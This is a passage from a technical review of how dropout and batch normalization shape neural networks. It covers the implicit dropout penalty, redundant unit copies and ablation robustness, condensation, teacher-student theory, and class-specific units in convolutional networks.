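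The theorem does not carry over directly to ReLU networks, because rotating the hidden layer changes what a ReLU network computes. Contributions therefore cannot be freely redistributed among units that detect different patterns. However, splitting one unit into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, keeps the function the same, and the two copies together incur half the original unit's penalty. Zhang and Xu connect the penalty to condensation, the clustering of units' input weights into a few shared orientations.

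### Testing the penalty in a nonlinear network

Zhang and Xu also checked whether the penalty reproduces the effect of dropout in practice. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on the first 1,000 images of MNIST, either with dropout or with the penalty added to the loss instead. The two methods gave similar test accuracy across a range of dropout rates, over 88 percent, compared with 79 percent for a network trained with neither. The final ordinary loss was also almost the same for both methods, as was the final penalty.

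This test used a small learning rate of 0.005 because dropout has a second average effect, which acts like a penalty on large weight corrections and grows with the learning rate. In another comparison, adding the penalty on contributions gave almost the same test accuracy as dropout, while adding only the second effect improved accuracy slightly.

The experiment is good evidence that the penalty accounts for dropout's accuracy gain in a small-data setting. It is less certain that the explicit penalty would give the same tolerance to missing units, because Zhang and Xu did not compare ablation curves, and a network that uses only the penalty is trained without zeroed units.

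### Reliance on units and reliance on directions

The rotation in the equalization argument changes a linear network's dropout penalty but not the function it computes. Dropout removes individual units rather than weighted sums of them, so the penalty depends on how the network divides a signal among its units. The penalty discourages reliance on each unit but not on the signal the units share.

In a two-unit example, each unit has an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, so each contributes half of an output of 1. The same activations can be written along two other axes, a shared direction s = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and a difference direction t = (a₁ − a₂)/√2. For this input, s is 1.41 and t is 0. The output depends only on s.

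| Removed | Remaining output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| One unit | 0.5 |
| Shared direction s | 0 |
| Difference direction t | 1 |

At d = 0.3 the penalty for this arrangement is 0.21. A network with one unit for s and another for t would produce the same output, but its penalty would be 0.43 because the unit for s would supply all of that output. Both networks fail completely without s, even though the first has a lower penalty.

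With k equal units, removing one unit loses 1/k of the output, while removing their shared direction loses all of it, whatever the value of k. Dropout rarely removes the whole direction during training, because it would have to drop every unit that carries it in the same step. At a dropout rate of d = 0.3, this happens in 9 percent of steps for two units and in about one step in 15,000 for eight.

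A linear network with a single output is the extreme case. At the optimum, all its hidden units respond to the same weighted sum of the inputs, differing at most in sign and scale, and contribute equally to the output. Removing one unit from a layer of 100 reduces the output by 1 percent, but the network still depends entirely on that one weighted sum.

Ablation of single units cannot detect this, so a flat ablation curve is compatible with heavy reliance on one direction that many units share.

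### Classification losses

The exact formula depends on squared error, but classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability given to the correct class. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long, 2015) analyzes the two-class version, logistic loss, in a linear classifier with dropout on its input features. Such a classifier also models a deep network's output layer, with the last hidden units as the features.

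With logistic loss, the penalty for relying on one feature has an upper limit. If a two-class classifier uses a single feature with a very large weight, dropping that feature leaves it assigning probability 0.5 to each class, at a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Dropout removes the feature with probability d, so the penalty approaches d·ln 2, which is 0.21 at d = 0.3. For a feature that is often zero, the limit falls in proportion to how often the feature is active. Under squared error, by contrast, doubling a unit's contribution always quadruples its penalty.

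Sharing still reduces the penalty when features agree. If k features always point to the same class and all have very large weights, the classifier gives even odds only when dropout removes all of them. The penalty is then about dᵏ·ln 2, which at d = 0.3 is 0.06 for two features and 0.006 for four. But if two features sometimes point to different classes, the penalty grows without limit as their weights increase together.

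Dropout can increase reliance on a single strong feature. Helmbold and Long construct a task in which one feature is right 90 percent of the time and each of the others only slightly more than half the time. A majority vote among the weak features is always correct, and sufficiently mild weight decay finds a perfect classifier. But because the weak features disagree with each other on every example, dropout at a rate of 0.5 with more than 125 features puts too much weight on the strong feature and misclassifies at least 10 percent of cases.

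This is a serious exception to the idea that dropout always spreads influence, and it concerns the kind of loss most classifiers use. But the features in this example are fixed, while a hidden layer learns its features. A network could therefore learn several units that carry the strong signal, which would make it rely less on each unit but no less on their shared direction.

For deep networks trained on cross-entropy, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, derive an approximate penalty. For each unit it is

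(d/2q) · a_j² · g_jᵀHg_j

where g_j contains the rates at which the class scores change with the unit's activation, and H measures how sensitive the loss is to those scores. Adding up this quantity over all units in all layers with dropout gives the total. For squared error on the last hidden layer, it reduces to the exact penalty.

H makes the penalty depend on the network's confidence. Its diagonal entries are p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to a class. This is 0.25 at a probability of 50 percent and about 0.01 at 99 percent, so the penalty on a unit's contribution is much smaller for images that the network classifies confidently.

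Wei and colleagues tested the approximation on language models, which classify by predicting which word in a vocabulary comes next. The table gives results for a recurrent network on Penn Treebank, a collection of about 888,000 words and symbols. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely choices that would make the next word as uncertain as it is for the model, so lower is better.

| Training method | Best validation perplexity |
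|---|---|
| Weight decay | 112.04 |
| Penalty with equal weights in place of H | 108.76 |
| Approximate dropout penalty | 84.52 |
| Dropout | 73.76 |
| Approximate penalty plus random noise | 72.99 |

The version with equal weights, which is closest to the squared-error formula, barely improved on weight decay. Most of dropout's benefit came from the penalty with H, and the rest from the randomness of the weight updates, which Wei and colleagues imitated by adding noise. On a much larger text collection, the randomness gave no extra benefit, and a transformer reached a perplexity of 24.12 with the penalty, 23.39 with dropout and 29.45 with neither.

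### Several layers and very wide layers

Dropout below a ReLU layer can shift the network's average output as well as make the output fluctuate, so the exact derivation fails. Helmbold and Long give an example in their 2016 paper with inputs 1 and −1, a target of 8, two hidden ReLU units, and all weights equal to 1. In the full network the inputs cancel, so the output is 0 and the squared error is 64. With a dropout rate of 0.5 on both inputs and hidden units, dropout sometimes removes only the −1 input, and the output can then be 4 or 8. The average squared error under dropout is 54, so the penalty is −10.

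When the penalty is negative, the network's fluctuations under dropout lower the training objective. Helmbold and Long also show that the penalty in deep networks can depend on the labels and can grow exponentially with depth. Morcos and colleagues used two hidden layers, so the formula for the last hidden layer describes only part of what dropout did in their networks.

*On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Mianjy and Arora, 2019) extends the theory to deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs, with dropout in every hidden layer. The penalty gains extra terms for paths that pass through units in several layers, and an equalized network spreads its influence evenly over those paths too. The optimum is always equalized when the network has one output, but for several outputs Mianjy and Arora prove only that an equalized optimum exists if the strongest relationship between inputs and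 outputs is sufficiently stronger than the next. A higher dropout rate, more layers or narrower layers make this condition easier to meet.

Transformers also use attention, which combines information from different positions in the input. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) notes that the formula for two-layer networks has limitations in transformers, and proposes transformer penalties that need no random masks.

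Other recent theoretical work, including Mori and Mignacco's *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025), returns to simpler networks. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) study what happens to the penalty as a hidden layer becomes very wide. In their model, which uses squared error, each of n units contributes on the order of 1/n of the output. The penalty survives in the limit only if both the learning rate and the keep probability shrink at least roughly in proportion to 1/n, and such learning rates are too small for practical use.

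The penalty disappears at ordinary dropout rates, which fits the 1/k rule. If 2,048 units share an output of 1 equally, the penalty at d = 0.3 is only about 0.0002. In very wide layers, the remaining effect of dropout is the random choice of which units to update at each step. Chizat and colleagues tested this effect in a ReLU network with 4,000 hidden units, trained with logistic loss to separate two classes of MNIST digits. Applying the masks only to the weight updates worked almost as well as ordinary dropout. Applying them only when computing the output gave no improvement or made performance worse.

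The penalty may thus explain little of dropout's gain in accuracy in wide networks, even though it explained nearly all of the gain in Zhang and Xu's experiment. This conclusion does not extend to the penalty's effect on reliance, because Chizat and colleagues assume that each unit's output stays bounded, so no unit in their model can dominate a very wide layer. A unit in a real network can dominate such a layer, and under squared error its penalty would be as large in a layer of 4,000 units as in a layer of ten.

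## Redundant copies and why the protection fades

The dropout penalty is smaller when several units share a contribution, so training with dropout should leave a network with spare copies of the information it uses. Morcos and colleagues used the same idea, but not the penalty, to make their prediction about the limits of dropout.

### The copying argument

The argument concerns a memorizing network and has four steps.

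1. Given enough capacity, the network can guard against dropout by copying the information in one direction to several others. Dropout then causes an error only when it hits all the copies at once.
2. Training favors only the smallest number of copies that protects against the dropout rate in use.
3. Removing units up to that rate therefore does little harm, because at least one copy of most information survives.
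4. Removing more units destroys the last copy of some information, and the network turns out to depend on single directions after all.

The ablation curves for shuffled labels fit this account, but Morcos and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not look for copies in the networks. Step 2 is the least certain. If it is wrong and training keeps adding copies, the network could lose far more units than dropout ever removed, and even a low dropout rate would prevent reliance on single units.

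### A worked model

An illustrative model shows how much protection a given number of copies provides. Suppose that a network stores each item of information in k units, that any one of them is enough, and that ablation removes each unit independently with probability f. The network then loses an item with probability f^k. If it needs n items to give the right answer, the probability that all of them survive is

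P = (1 − f^k)^n

The table gives this probability for ten items.

| Copies of each item | f = 0.1 | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

To apply step 2, suppose training adds copies of each item until all ten items survive in at least 95 percent of training steps. That takes three copies of each at a dropout rate of 0.1, four at 0.2 and five at 0.3. A network trained at 0.1 would then be well protected at that rate but poorly protected at 0.5, as Morcos and colleagues argued.

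The decline is steep but smooth. With three copies, the probability falls from 0.99 at f = 0.1 to 0.92 at 0.2, 0.76 at 0.3 and 0.52 at 0.4. It doesn't drop suddenly at the training rate, because that rate affects the curve only through the number of copies. Similarly, the memorizing networks' accuracy started to fall soon after the training rate. In the networks Pan and colleagues trained on correctly labelled MNIST, accuracy fell too gradually to mark a clear breaking point, which is one reason they used the loss to locate the breakdown.

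Raising the dropout rate may help so little because, in the model, going from 0.1 to 0.3 adds only two copies. This moves the point at which the ten items have an even chance of surviving from f = 0.41 to f = 0.58.

The steepness of the curve depends on how many stored items each answer needs. An answer that needs only one item, stored in three copies, still survives 87.5 percent of the time when half the units are removed. So if copying explains why the memorizing networks are fragile, each of their answers probably draws on many items.

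Real units depart from the model in two ways. First, their contributions add up, so losing half the copies of an item halves its signal. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so a weakened signal can still be enough if the competing scores have shrunk too, but it can also become too weak before the last copy is gone. Second, each unit in a network that memorizes all the labels must help store many of them, so removing it damages many labels at once. MNIST has 60,000 training images, while the Morcos networks had 4,096 hidden units, too few to reserve one for each label.

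### What limits the number of copies

Under squared error, the dropout penalty does not limit how many copies of a unit a network makes. Cavazza, Lane and colleagues (2017) prove this in *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization* for a problem equivalent to training a linear network with one hidden layer, which is to approximate a fixed matrix X by a product UVᵀ. Each pair of matching columns in U and V acts like the outgoing and incoming weights of one hidden unit, and dropout removes whole pairs at random.

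The proof works by duplicating every column of any solution and multiplying all the entries by 1/√2. This leaves the product UVᵀ unchanged but halves the penalty, as splitting a hidden unit into two copies does. Each repetition halves the penalty again, so with unlimited columns it can get arbitrarily close to zero at any fixed dropout rate.

Cavazza and colleagues wanted dropout to keep the factorization small, so they made the dropout rate increase with the number of columns. If q₁ is the keep probability for a single column pair, the keep probability for n pairs is

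q(n) = q₁ / (n − (n − 1)q₁)

Doubling the number of pairs now doubles the multiplier in front of the penalty, so duplicating pairs no longer lowers the penalty. With q₁ = 0.9, the keep probability is 0.47 for ten pairs and 0.08 for a hundred, which leaves an average of 4.7 and 8.3 pairs active at each step. This average never exceeds 9, however many pairs there are. In simulations with noisy matrices, this rule recovered the simple underlying structure, while a fixed dropout rate did not.

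The condition Chizat and colleagues found for very wide layers is similar, because a keep probability proportional to 1/n holds the average number of active units constant as the layer grows. At a dropout rate of 0.3, a layer of 2,048 units has about 1,434 active units at a typical training step. The penalty alone therefore sets no minimum number of copies in such a layer, so something else must drive step 2.

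Diminishing returns are one possible explanation. In the worked model, a fourth copy raises the chance that all ten items survive a dropout rate of 0.1 only from 0.990 to 0.999, but it raises the chance that they survive an ablation of half the units from 0.26 to 0.52. Training may therefore never produce the copies that would matter most under heavier removal, because they barely reduce the training loss. This is a soft version of step 2, in which the pressure to copy never reaches zero but becomes too weak to compete with other pressures.

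Items compete for units because a network's width is limited. Each unit that holds a copy of one item is less available for others, and a memorizing network always has more labels to store. The memorizing networks in the Morcos experiment also reached a worse final fit at higher dropout rates, as one would expect if extra copies took up space that other labels needed.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found more direct signs of this competition. They trained small networks to determine whether groups of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones, with hidden layers of 16 to 128 units and dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. To count the features in a hidden layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If p_i is feature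 i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four equally active features give F = 4, while shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent give only 2.6.

Dropout steadily reduced the effective number of features, by up to 50 percent, and most sharply in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundant copies used up capacity, so the networks discarded less essential features. Wider networks had more capacity and lost fewer features. But accuracy fell along with the number of features, so some networks may have learned less, whether or not they made redundant copies. Bereska and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

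### More room for copies with true labels

Networks trained on true labels may avoid the limit because they have less to store. One rule can cover many images, but arbitrary labels must be memorized individually, so Morcos and colleagues expected memorization to use more of a network's capacity.

In the worked model, the freed capacity can hold extra copies. A layer of 2,048 units has room for three copies each of about 680 items, or 20 copies each of about 100. With 20 copies, the probability that all ten items needed for an answer survive is 0.99 when 70 percent of the units are removed and 0.27 when 90 percent are removed. With three copies, the probability is below 0.27 even when only 50 percent are removed.

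Having room for redundant copies does not explain why training would create them, since extra copies bring diminishing returns with true labels too. A wide layer may develop them without dropout. Many of its randomly initialized units already respond to the same pen stroke, for example, and training can strengthen them all. This redundancy would not depend on the dropout rate, which would explain why the curves are similar at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

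The argument also holds only if the memorizing network uses a substantial part of its capacity, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. If the network is much wider than its training set requires, it could memorize every label and still have plenty of units left for redundant copies.

### Condensation as evidence of copying

Zhang and Xu found that dropout produces condensation in trained networks, meaning that many hidden units end up sharing a few orientations. A unit's orientation is the direction of its incoming weight vector, including the bias. Two ReLU units with the same orientation have proportional activations for every input, so each is a scaled copy of the other.

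A two-unit example shows how the penalty leads to this. Suppose a network with two ReLU units has to fit two data points whose targets, 2 and 4, are the outputs of a single ReLU unit that is active on both. The two hidden units' contributions must add up to 2 on the first point and 4 on the second.

| First unit | Second unit | Sum of squared contributions |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 4) | 20 |
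| (2, 4) | (0, 0) | 20 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 10 |

All three arrangements fit the data perfectly. In the first, each unit fits one data point, as a network might do if it stored its examples separately. In the second, one unit produces the whole output and the other is inactive. The third, with two identical units, has half the penalty of either of the others. If part of one unit's contribution points away from (2, 4), the other unit has to cancel it, and both the part and its cancellation add to the penalty. The penalty is therefore smallest when both units contribute in the same proportion as the target, which forces their input weights to share the target unit's orientation.

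The example needs at least two data points. With only one, a unit's contribution is a single number, which many different orientations can produce. Zhang and Xu note that dropout causes no condensation in that case.

Their theorem extends the idea to any number of ReLU units, for a network with one input, one hidden layer and an additional straight-line term. Each unit adds a line with one bend, so the network's output is a curve made of straight pieces. Suppose this curve passes through every training point. The solution cannot be a minimum of the penalty if two units that face the same way bend at different places between the same two neighbouring interior points, or if the curve switches between bending upward and bending downward more often than the data require. In either case, an arbitrarily small change to the weights can reduce the penalty and still fit every point.

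The theorem does not determine how many copies training makes, or whether training reaches such a minimum. It also allows different bends in different intervals. More training points mean more intervals, so a network that has to fit many unrelated values can keep many distinct groups of units, with fewer copies in each. This is consistent with the idea that memorization leaves fewer units for redundant copies.

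The experiments cover more cases than the theorem. Zhang and Xu trained networks with 1,000 tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped activation function) to fit a curve, using starting weights that ordinarily change little during training. Without dropout, the input weights stayed close to where they began, but with a dropout rate of 0.1 they condensed onto a few orientations. Random noise from training on only two examples at a time did not have this effect. Adding either dropout or the explicit penalty to a network already trained without dropout moved it to a condensed solution, which is good evidence that the penalty is responsible.

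Condensation makes a large network behave like a small one. In another experiment, networks with 1,000 units were trained on a function generated by two tanh units with six free parameters. With dropout, they generalized well once they had more than six training examples, but they generalized badly without it.

Zhang and Xu trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without a dropout rate of 0.5. They measured the share of distinct units in a layer, which they call the effective ratio. To calculate it, they find the fewest reference orientations needed for every unit to have a similarity of at least 0.95 to one of them, then divide that number by the number of units. If 20 orientations are enough for 100 units, the ratio is 0.2. The ratio was lower with dropout in both convolutional layers they examined.

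This is the best evidence that dropout creates copies in a realistic classifier, but Zhang and Xu did not remove units from these networks, so it is unclear how much protection the copies gave. A full test of the copying argument would count the groups in memorizing networks trained at several dropout rates and check whether the number of copies per group rises with the rate.

### Shared signal and independent noise

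Dropout also makes units more independent of each other, which seems to contradict having redundant copies. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco derive this effect exactly for a simplified network. In their teacher-student model, a fixed "teacher" network with M hidden units labels random inputs, and a "student" network with K hidden units learns from those labels, which include random noise with variance σ². The student sees a new example at every step, and all its outgoing weights stay fixed at one. When the inputs have very many dimensions, a small set of differential equations describes the whole course of training. A single simulated run with 50,000 input dimensions followed the equations closely.

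With one teacher unit and two student units, the incoming weights of student unit i split into two parts:

w_i = R_i w* + n_i

The vector w* contains the teacher's weights, and R_i measures how much of that signal unit i has learned. The remainder n_i is at right angles to w* and comes from random features of the examples and their labels. Both units can learn the same signal, which makes them copies for the purposes of the task, while their noise parts are independent and point in different directions.

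Early in training, each unit's noise grows in proportion to q, the keep probability, because the unit learns only when it is active. The overlap between two units' noise grows in proportion to q², because both units must be active at the same step to absorb the same noise. If the weights start at zero, the correlation between the two units' noise is therefore about q, or 0.68 at a dropout rate of 0.32. Without dropout it is 1, because the units receive identical updates.

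The benefit comes from adding the units' outputs together. Suppose m units carry the same amount of signal R, with noise of size s and correlation ρ between any two of them. Treating the units as linear, the ratio of squared signal to squared noise in their sum is

(R²/s²) · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table gives this ratio relative to that of a single unit.

| Number of units | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
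|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.78 | 8 |

Extra copies of a unit improve accuracy when their noise is independent, because their errors partly cancel, but exact copies with the same noise do not help. In the two-unit student, a dropout rate of 0.32 substantially reduced the overlap between the units' noise. It also weakened each unit's alignment with the teacher, since each unit learned from fewer examples. The reduction in shared noise mattered more, so the full network made smaller errors than one trained without dropout.

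The protection also fades gradually because the network averages over the copies. If eight units carry the same signal with independent noise, removing four of them halves the signal-to-noise ratio of the average. The network can therefore start to make mistakes well before it loses the last copy of the signal.

### The best dropout rate depends on label noise

The same trade-off determines how much dropout is useful. For the start of training, Mori and Mignacco's formula for the best keep probability is equivalent to solving

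3q + 4(K − 1)q² = 6M / (η(M + 3σ²))

where η is the learning rate, and q = 1 if the solution is larger than 1. More label noise makes the right-hand side smaller and so lowers q. A student with more hidden units also needs a lower q, because more units can pick up the same noise.

With two student units, one teacher unit and a learning rate fixed at 1, the best dropout rate is 0.09 for noise-free labels, 0.51 at a noise variance of 0.5 and 0.66 at a variance of 1. Tuning the learning rate as well removes dropout's advantage, and the best combination early in training uses no dropout.

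After this early stage, the student often reaches a plateau, where every student unit has learned the same equal mixture of all the teacher units. With a very small learning rate, the weights have almost no noise, but a little dropout still helps slightly. For students with many more hidden units than the teacher, the best dropout rate on the plateau is 1/12, or about 0.08, whatever the teacher's size. Larger learning rates make the weights noisy again, and the best dropout rate again rises with label noise.

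The best dropout rate can also change during training. In *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) calculate the schedule that gives the lowest final error in the two-unit student. It starts with no dropout, so that both units learn the signal quickly, and raises the rate once their alignment with the teacher levels off. With noisier labels, the increase should begin earlier and be steeper.

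### When units stay too similar

Without dropout, the plateau is unstable. Small differences between the student units grow until each unit aligns mainly with one teacher unit or becomes inactive. Mori and Mignacco call this specialization, but a unit specialized to one teacher unit need not respond to a single class.

Heavy dropout can prevent specialization. For students and teachers of equal size and a small learning rate, Mori and Mignacco find a critical keep probability below which the plateau becomes stable, so the student never specializes, however long it trains. If the teacher has one unit for feature A and another for feature B, both student units continue to respond to the same mixture of A and B. Because the two units are copies of each other, the network cannot represent the features separately.

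Whether this is harmful depends on how noisy the labels are. In simulations with two student units and one teacher unit, little or no dropout worked best when noise was low. When noise was high, an unspecialized student trained at a dropout rate of 0.3 had a lower error than a specialized one trained at 0.04. With moderate noise, the higher rate was better before specialization and the lower rate was better after it, so the best choice depended on the length of training.

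### Reconciling copies with independence

Units can condense despite independent noise if their shared signal is strong enough. Suppose two units have the same signal R and independent noise of size s. The similarity of their orientations is R²/(R² + s²). If the noise is a fifth the size of the signal, the similarity is 0.96, so the units would count as one group by Zhang and Xu's criterion. If the noise is half the signal, the similarity is only 0.80, and they would count as different.

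The learning rate partly determines which case applies. Zhang and Xu used small learning rates in their condensation experiments. In the teacher-student model, a small learning rate leaves the units on the plateau with almost no noise and nearly identical orientations, while a larger rate makes the independent parts more visible.

Zhang and Xu's networks see the same examples repeatedly and can adjust their outgoing weights, whereas the teacher-student model keeps these weights fixed and uses each example only once, so the student has no chance to memorize. Mori and Mignacco leave the effect of dropout on memorization to future work.

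A memorizing network has to store the random details that the student should ignore. Dropout makes units less likely to learn the same details in the same step, but every unit eventually learns a pattern common to many examples. If this carries over to networks that reuse their examples, dropout would leave many copies of shared patterns and few copies of individual labels. Heavy ablation would then destroy the memorized labels first, which is the difference Morcos and colleagues observed between shuffled and true labels.

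## Class-specific units in convolutional networks trained with dropout or batch normalization

If dropout spreads information over several units, no single unit in a layer with dropout should matter much for any one class. Zhou and colleagues tested this in AlexNet, which they trained on Places365, a set of 1.6 million photographs of 365 types of scene, such as bedrooms and waterfalls.

### Channel dropout in one layer

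Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of the network. The baseline had dropout only in its fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. The other version also dropped half of the 256 feature maps in conv5, the last convolutional layer, at each training step. It was 2 percent less accurate than the baseline.

They then removed units one at a time and recorded the largest accuracy drop each removal caused in any single class. In the baseline, removing one conv5 unit could lower a class's accuracy by as much as 50 percentage points. Channel dropout made this drop much smaller for all conv5 units. The small difference in overall accuracy is unlikely to explain a reduction across all of these units.

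A smaller drop could mean that the unit became less specific, or that it still detects beds, for example, but several other units do too. Zhou and colleagues also counted the conv5 units that matched a concept people can name, such as a bed or a wheel, and channel dropout greatly reduced this number as well. Copying a bed detector should not alone lower the count, because each clean copy would match the concept. Dropout therefore seems to have spread class information over units that are individually harder to interpret. But Zhou and colleagues did not report the class selectivity index for this network, so the evidence on selectivity is indirect.

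The max class accuracy drop increased in conv4, the layer below. Zhou and colleagues describe this as compensation for the dropout in conv5. Class-specific information apparently moved to a layer without dropout.

Suppose one conv4 unit responds to pillows and passes this signal to ten conv5 units. At a dropout rate of 0.5, about five of the ten are active at a typical training step, and all ten are off in only about one step in 1,000. The pillow signal nearly always gets through, even though it comes from a single conv4 unit. After training, removing that conv4 unit eliminates the whole signal, compared with a tenth for removing one conv5 unit.

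Dropout in conv5 directly penalizes reliance only on the units it switches off during training, so the network can rely less on single units in conv5 and more on single units in the layer below. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether dropout in every convolutional layer would prevent this shift or only lower accuracy further.

### Dropout in the layers above

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this link between channel dropout and fewer interpretable units. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues removed dropout from AlexNet and found more texture detectors in conv5 but fewer object detectors.

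The two experiments changed dropout in different layers.

| Network | Dropout in conv5 | Dropout in fc6 and fc7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, without dropout | No | No |
| Bau and colleagues, baseline | No | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, baseline | No | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, channel dropout | Yes | Yes |

Both baselines had dropout only above conv5. Bau and colleagues removed it from those layers, and Zhou and colleagues added it to conv5. Both results can be true if dropout above a layer encourages object detectors in that layer, while dropout within it breaks them up.

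The shift to conv4 suggests why this might happen. If dropout in conv5 pushes specific information down into conv4, dropout in fc6 and fc7 may push it down into conv5. The fully connected layers can assemble objects from textures using fragile combinations of units, but dropout makes those combinations unreliable, so it helps if conv5 already represents whole objects. Neither study tested this explanation, and accuracy also differed slightly between the networks, at 49.2 percent without dropout in the upper layers and 50.0 percent with it.

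Another experiment by Bau and colleagues shows that object detectors can form without dropout in fully connected layers. They removed those layers, connected conv5 to the output through an averaging step, and tripled the number of conv5 units to 768. Many more concept detectors appeared, and accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. This is consistent with the idea that conv5 becomes more specialized when the layers above it can do less, but the added units could also explain the increase in detectors.

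The two studies also report different quantities. The max class accuracy drop measures how much the network depends on a unit for one class. Network Dissection measures whether the unit's activity matches a labelled concept, which the network may or may not use.

1. Run the network on a collection of images in which people have labelled about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colors, mostly pixel by pixel.
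2. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions, and mark the image regions above that level.
3. Compare the marked region M with the region L that carries a given label, by dividing their overlap by their combined area:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and both areas are summed over the whole image collection. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best IoU exceeds 0.04.

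That threshold is lenient. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and the two regions share 200, the score is 200/3,800, or 0.053. The unit counts as a lamp detector even though four-fifths of the pixels it marks are not part of a lamp. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

Their main score for a layer is the number of different concepts that its units detect, so ten bed detectors count once. A layer full of redundant copies would score low even if every unit were easy to interpret. Texture detectors also add to the score, so gaining them can offset a loss of object detectors. The score also measures concepts rather than classes. Detecting beds helps a network recognize both bedrooms and youth hostels, so a perfect bed detector can have a modest class selectivity index.

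### Batch normalization

Batch normalization, another common training method, also changes how networks divide information among units. It was designed to make training faster and more stable. For each batch of training images, the network computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a unit's input sum. For a feature map, these cover all positions as well as all images. The network then replaces each value x with

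γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. At test time it uses values of μ and σ saved from training.

Morcos and colleagues trained their 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 four times with batch normalization and four times without, then removed feature maps in ten random orders. The networks with batch normalization were consistently and substantially more robust to these removals. Their feature maps also had much lower class selectivity but higher mutual information with the class.

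A less selective unit can carry more information, as the example of units A and B showed. Batch normalization seems to favor such units. Some of the gain in information could also come from having fewer dead feature maps, which carry no information. Morcos and colleagues found dead maps in the networks without batch normalization. But dead maps score 0 on the selectivity index, so having fewer of them would raise the average and cannot explain why selectivity fell.

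Batch normalization may lower selectivity because it keeps re-centring each unit's input. In a network without it, changes in the weights can push a unit's average input so far below zero that the ReLU outputs zero for all but a few images. When batch normalization is used, only the learned shift β can do this. If the normalized inputs follow a bell curve and γ is 1, a unit needs a β of about −1.3 to be active just 10 percent of the time. A network can learn such a shift during training, but Morcos and colleagues did not examine whether this happens.

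Bau and colleagues applied batch normalization to every convolutional layer of AlexNet and found significantly fewer interpretable units, even though accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 percent. They suggest that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, which replaces single units with weighted sums of units. In a separate test, they randomly rotated the 256 conv5 units of a trained network, and the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 percent. The rotation need not change the network's predictions, because the next layer can undo it.

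Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, checked that a network can also learn from rotated features. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3 percent accuracy and retrained the layers above from new starting weights. Accuracy reached 51.9 percent with the original features and 51.7 percent with rotated ones. A network therefore does not need concepts to align with single units to be accurate, and a training method can remove this alignment with little loss of accuracy.

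The rotation explanation is still only an intuition. Batch normalization rescales each unit separately without mixing units, so any rotation must come from how training changes the weights. Bau and colleagues did not measure this rotation.

Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to the five convolutional layers of their Places365 network, and accuracy stayed similar. The max class accuracy drop shrank in all the layers, including conv4, where it had increased with channel dropout. This would be expected if class information moves to untreated layers, because every convolutional layer was treated. Some of it could still have moved to the fully connected layers, which had no batch normalization.

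### An unequal comparison

Morcos and colleagues conclude that dropout reduces reliance on single directions only up to a point, whereas batch normalization discourages it more generally. But they tested the two methods under very different conditions.

| | Dropout | Batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Convolutional, 11 layers |
| Images | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
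| Labels | True or completely shuffled | True |
| Comparison | Dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | With and without the method |
| Class selectivity | Not reported | Lower with the method |

The limit of dropout's protection was clear only in the memorizing networks, and Morcos and colleagues report no corresponding test of batch normalization. Their experiments therefore don't show that batch normalization protects a network better than dropout does.

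Zhou and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison because they tested channel dropout and batch normalization in the same architecture on the same images. Channel dropout greatly reduced the importance of single conv5 units for individual classes. But they applied it to one convolutional layer and batch normalization to five, and only channel dropout lowered accuracy. A direct comparison would need cumulative ablation curves for convolutional networks trained with each method alone, with both, and with neither.

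Even that would not isolate the role of selectivity, because both methods also change many other aspects of training. Leavitt and Morcos call them indirect ways to change class selectivity in such experiments.

### A more recent test

The closest recent repetition of these measurements is by Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They trained several convolutional networks on a subset of ImageNet's animal and object classes, with and without 40 percent dropout. The networks included VGG-13, a plain stack of convolutional and fully connected layers, and ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, which have connections that let signals skip blocks of layers.

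For each unit in the penultimate layer, Dreyer and colleagues collected the 50 images that activated it most. They used DINOv2, a separate image model, to turn each image into a vector that represents its content. A unit's clarity is the average similarity between its images. Redundancy is the average similarity between each unit and its closest match elsewhere in the layer. In user studies, clarity scores correlated well with how easy people found it to identify a common theme.

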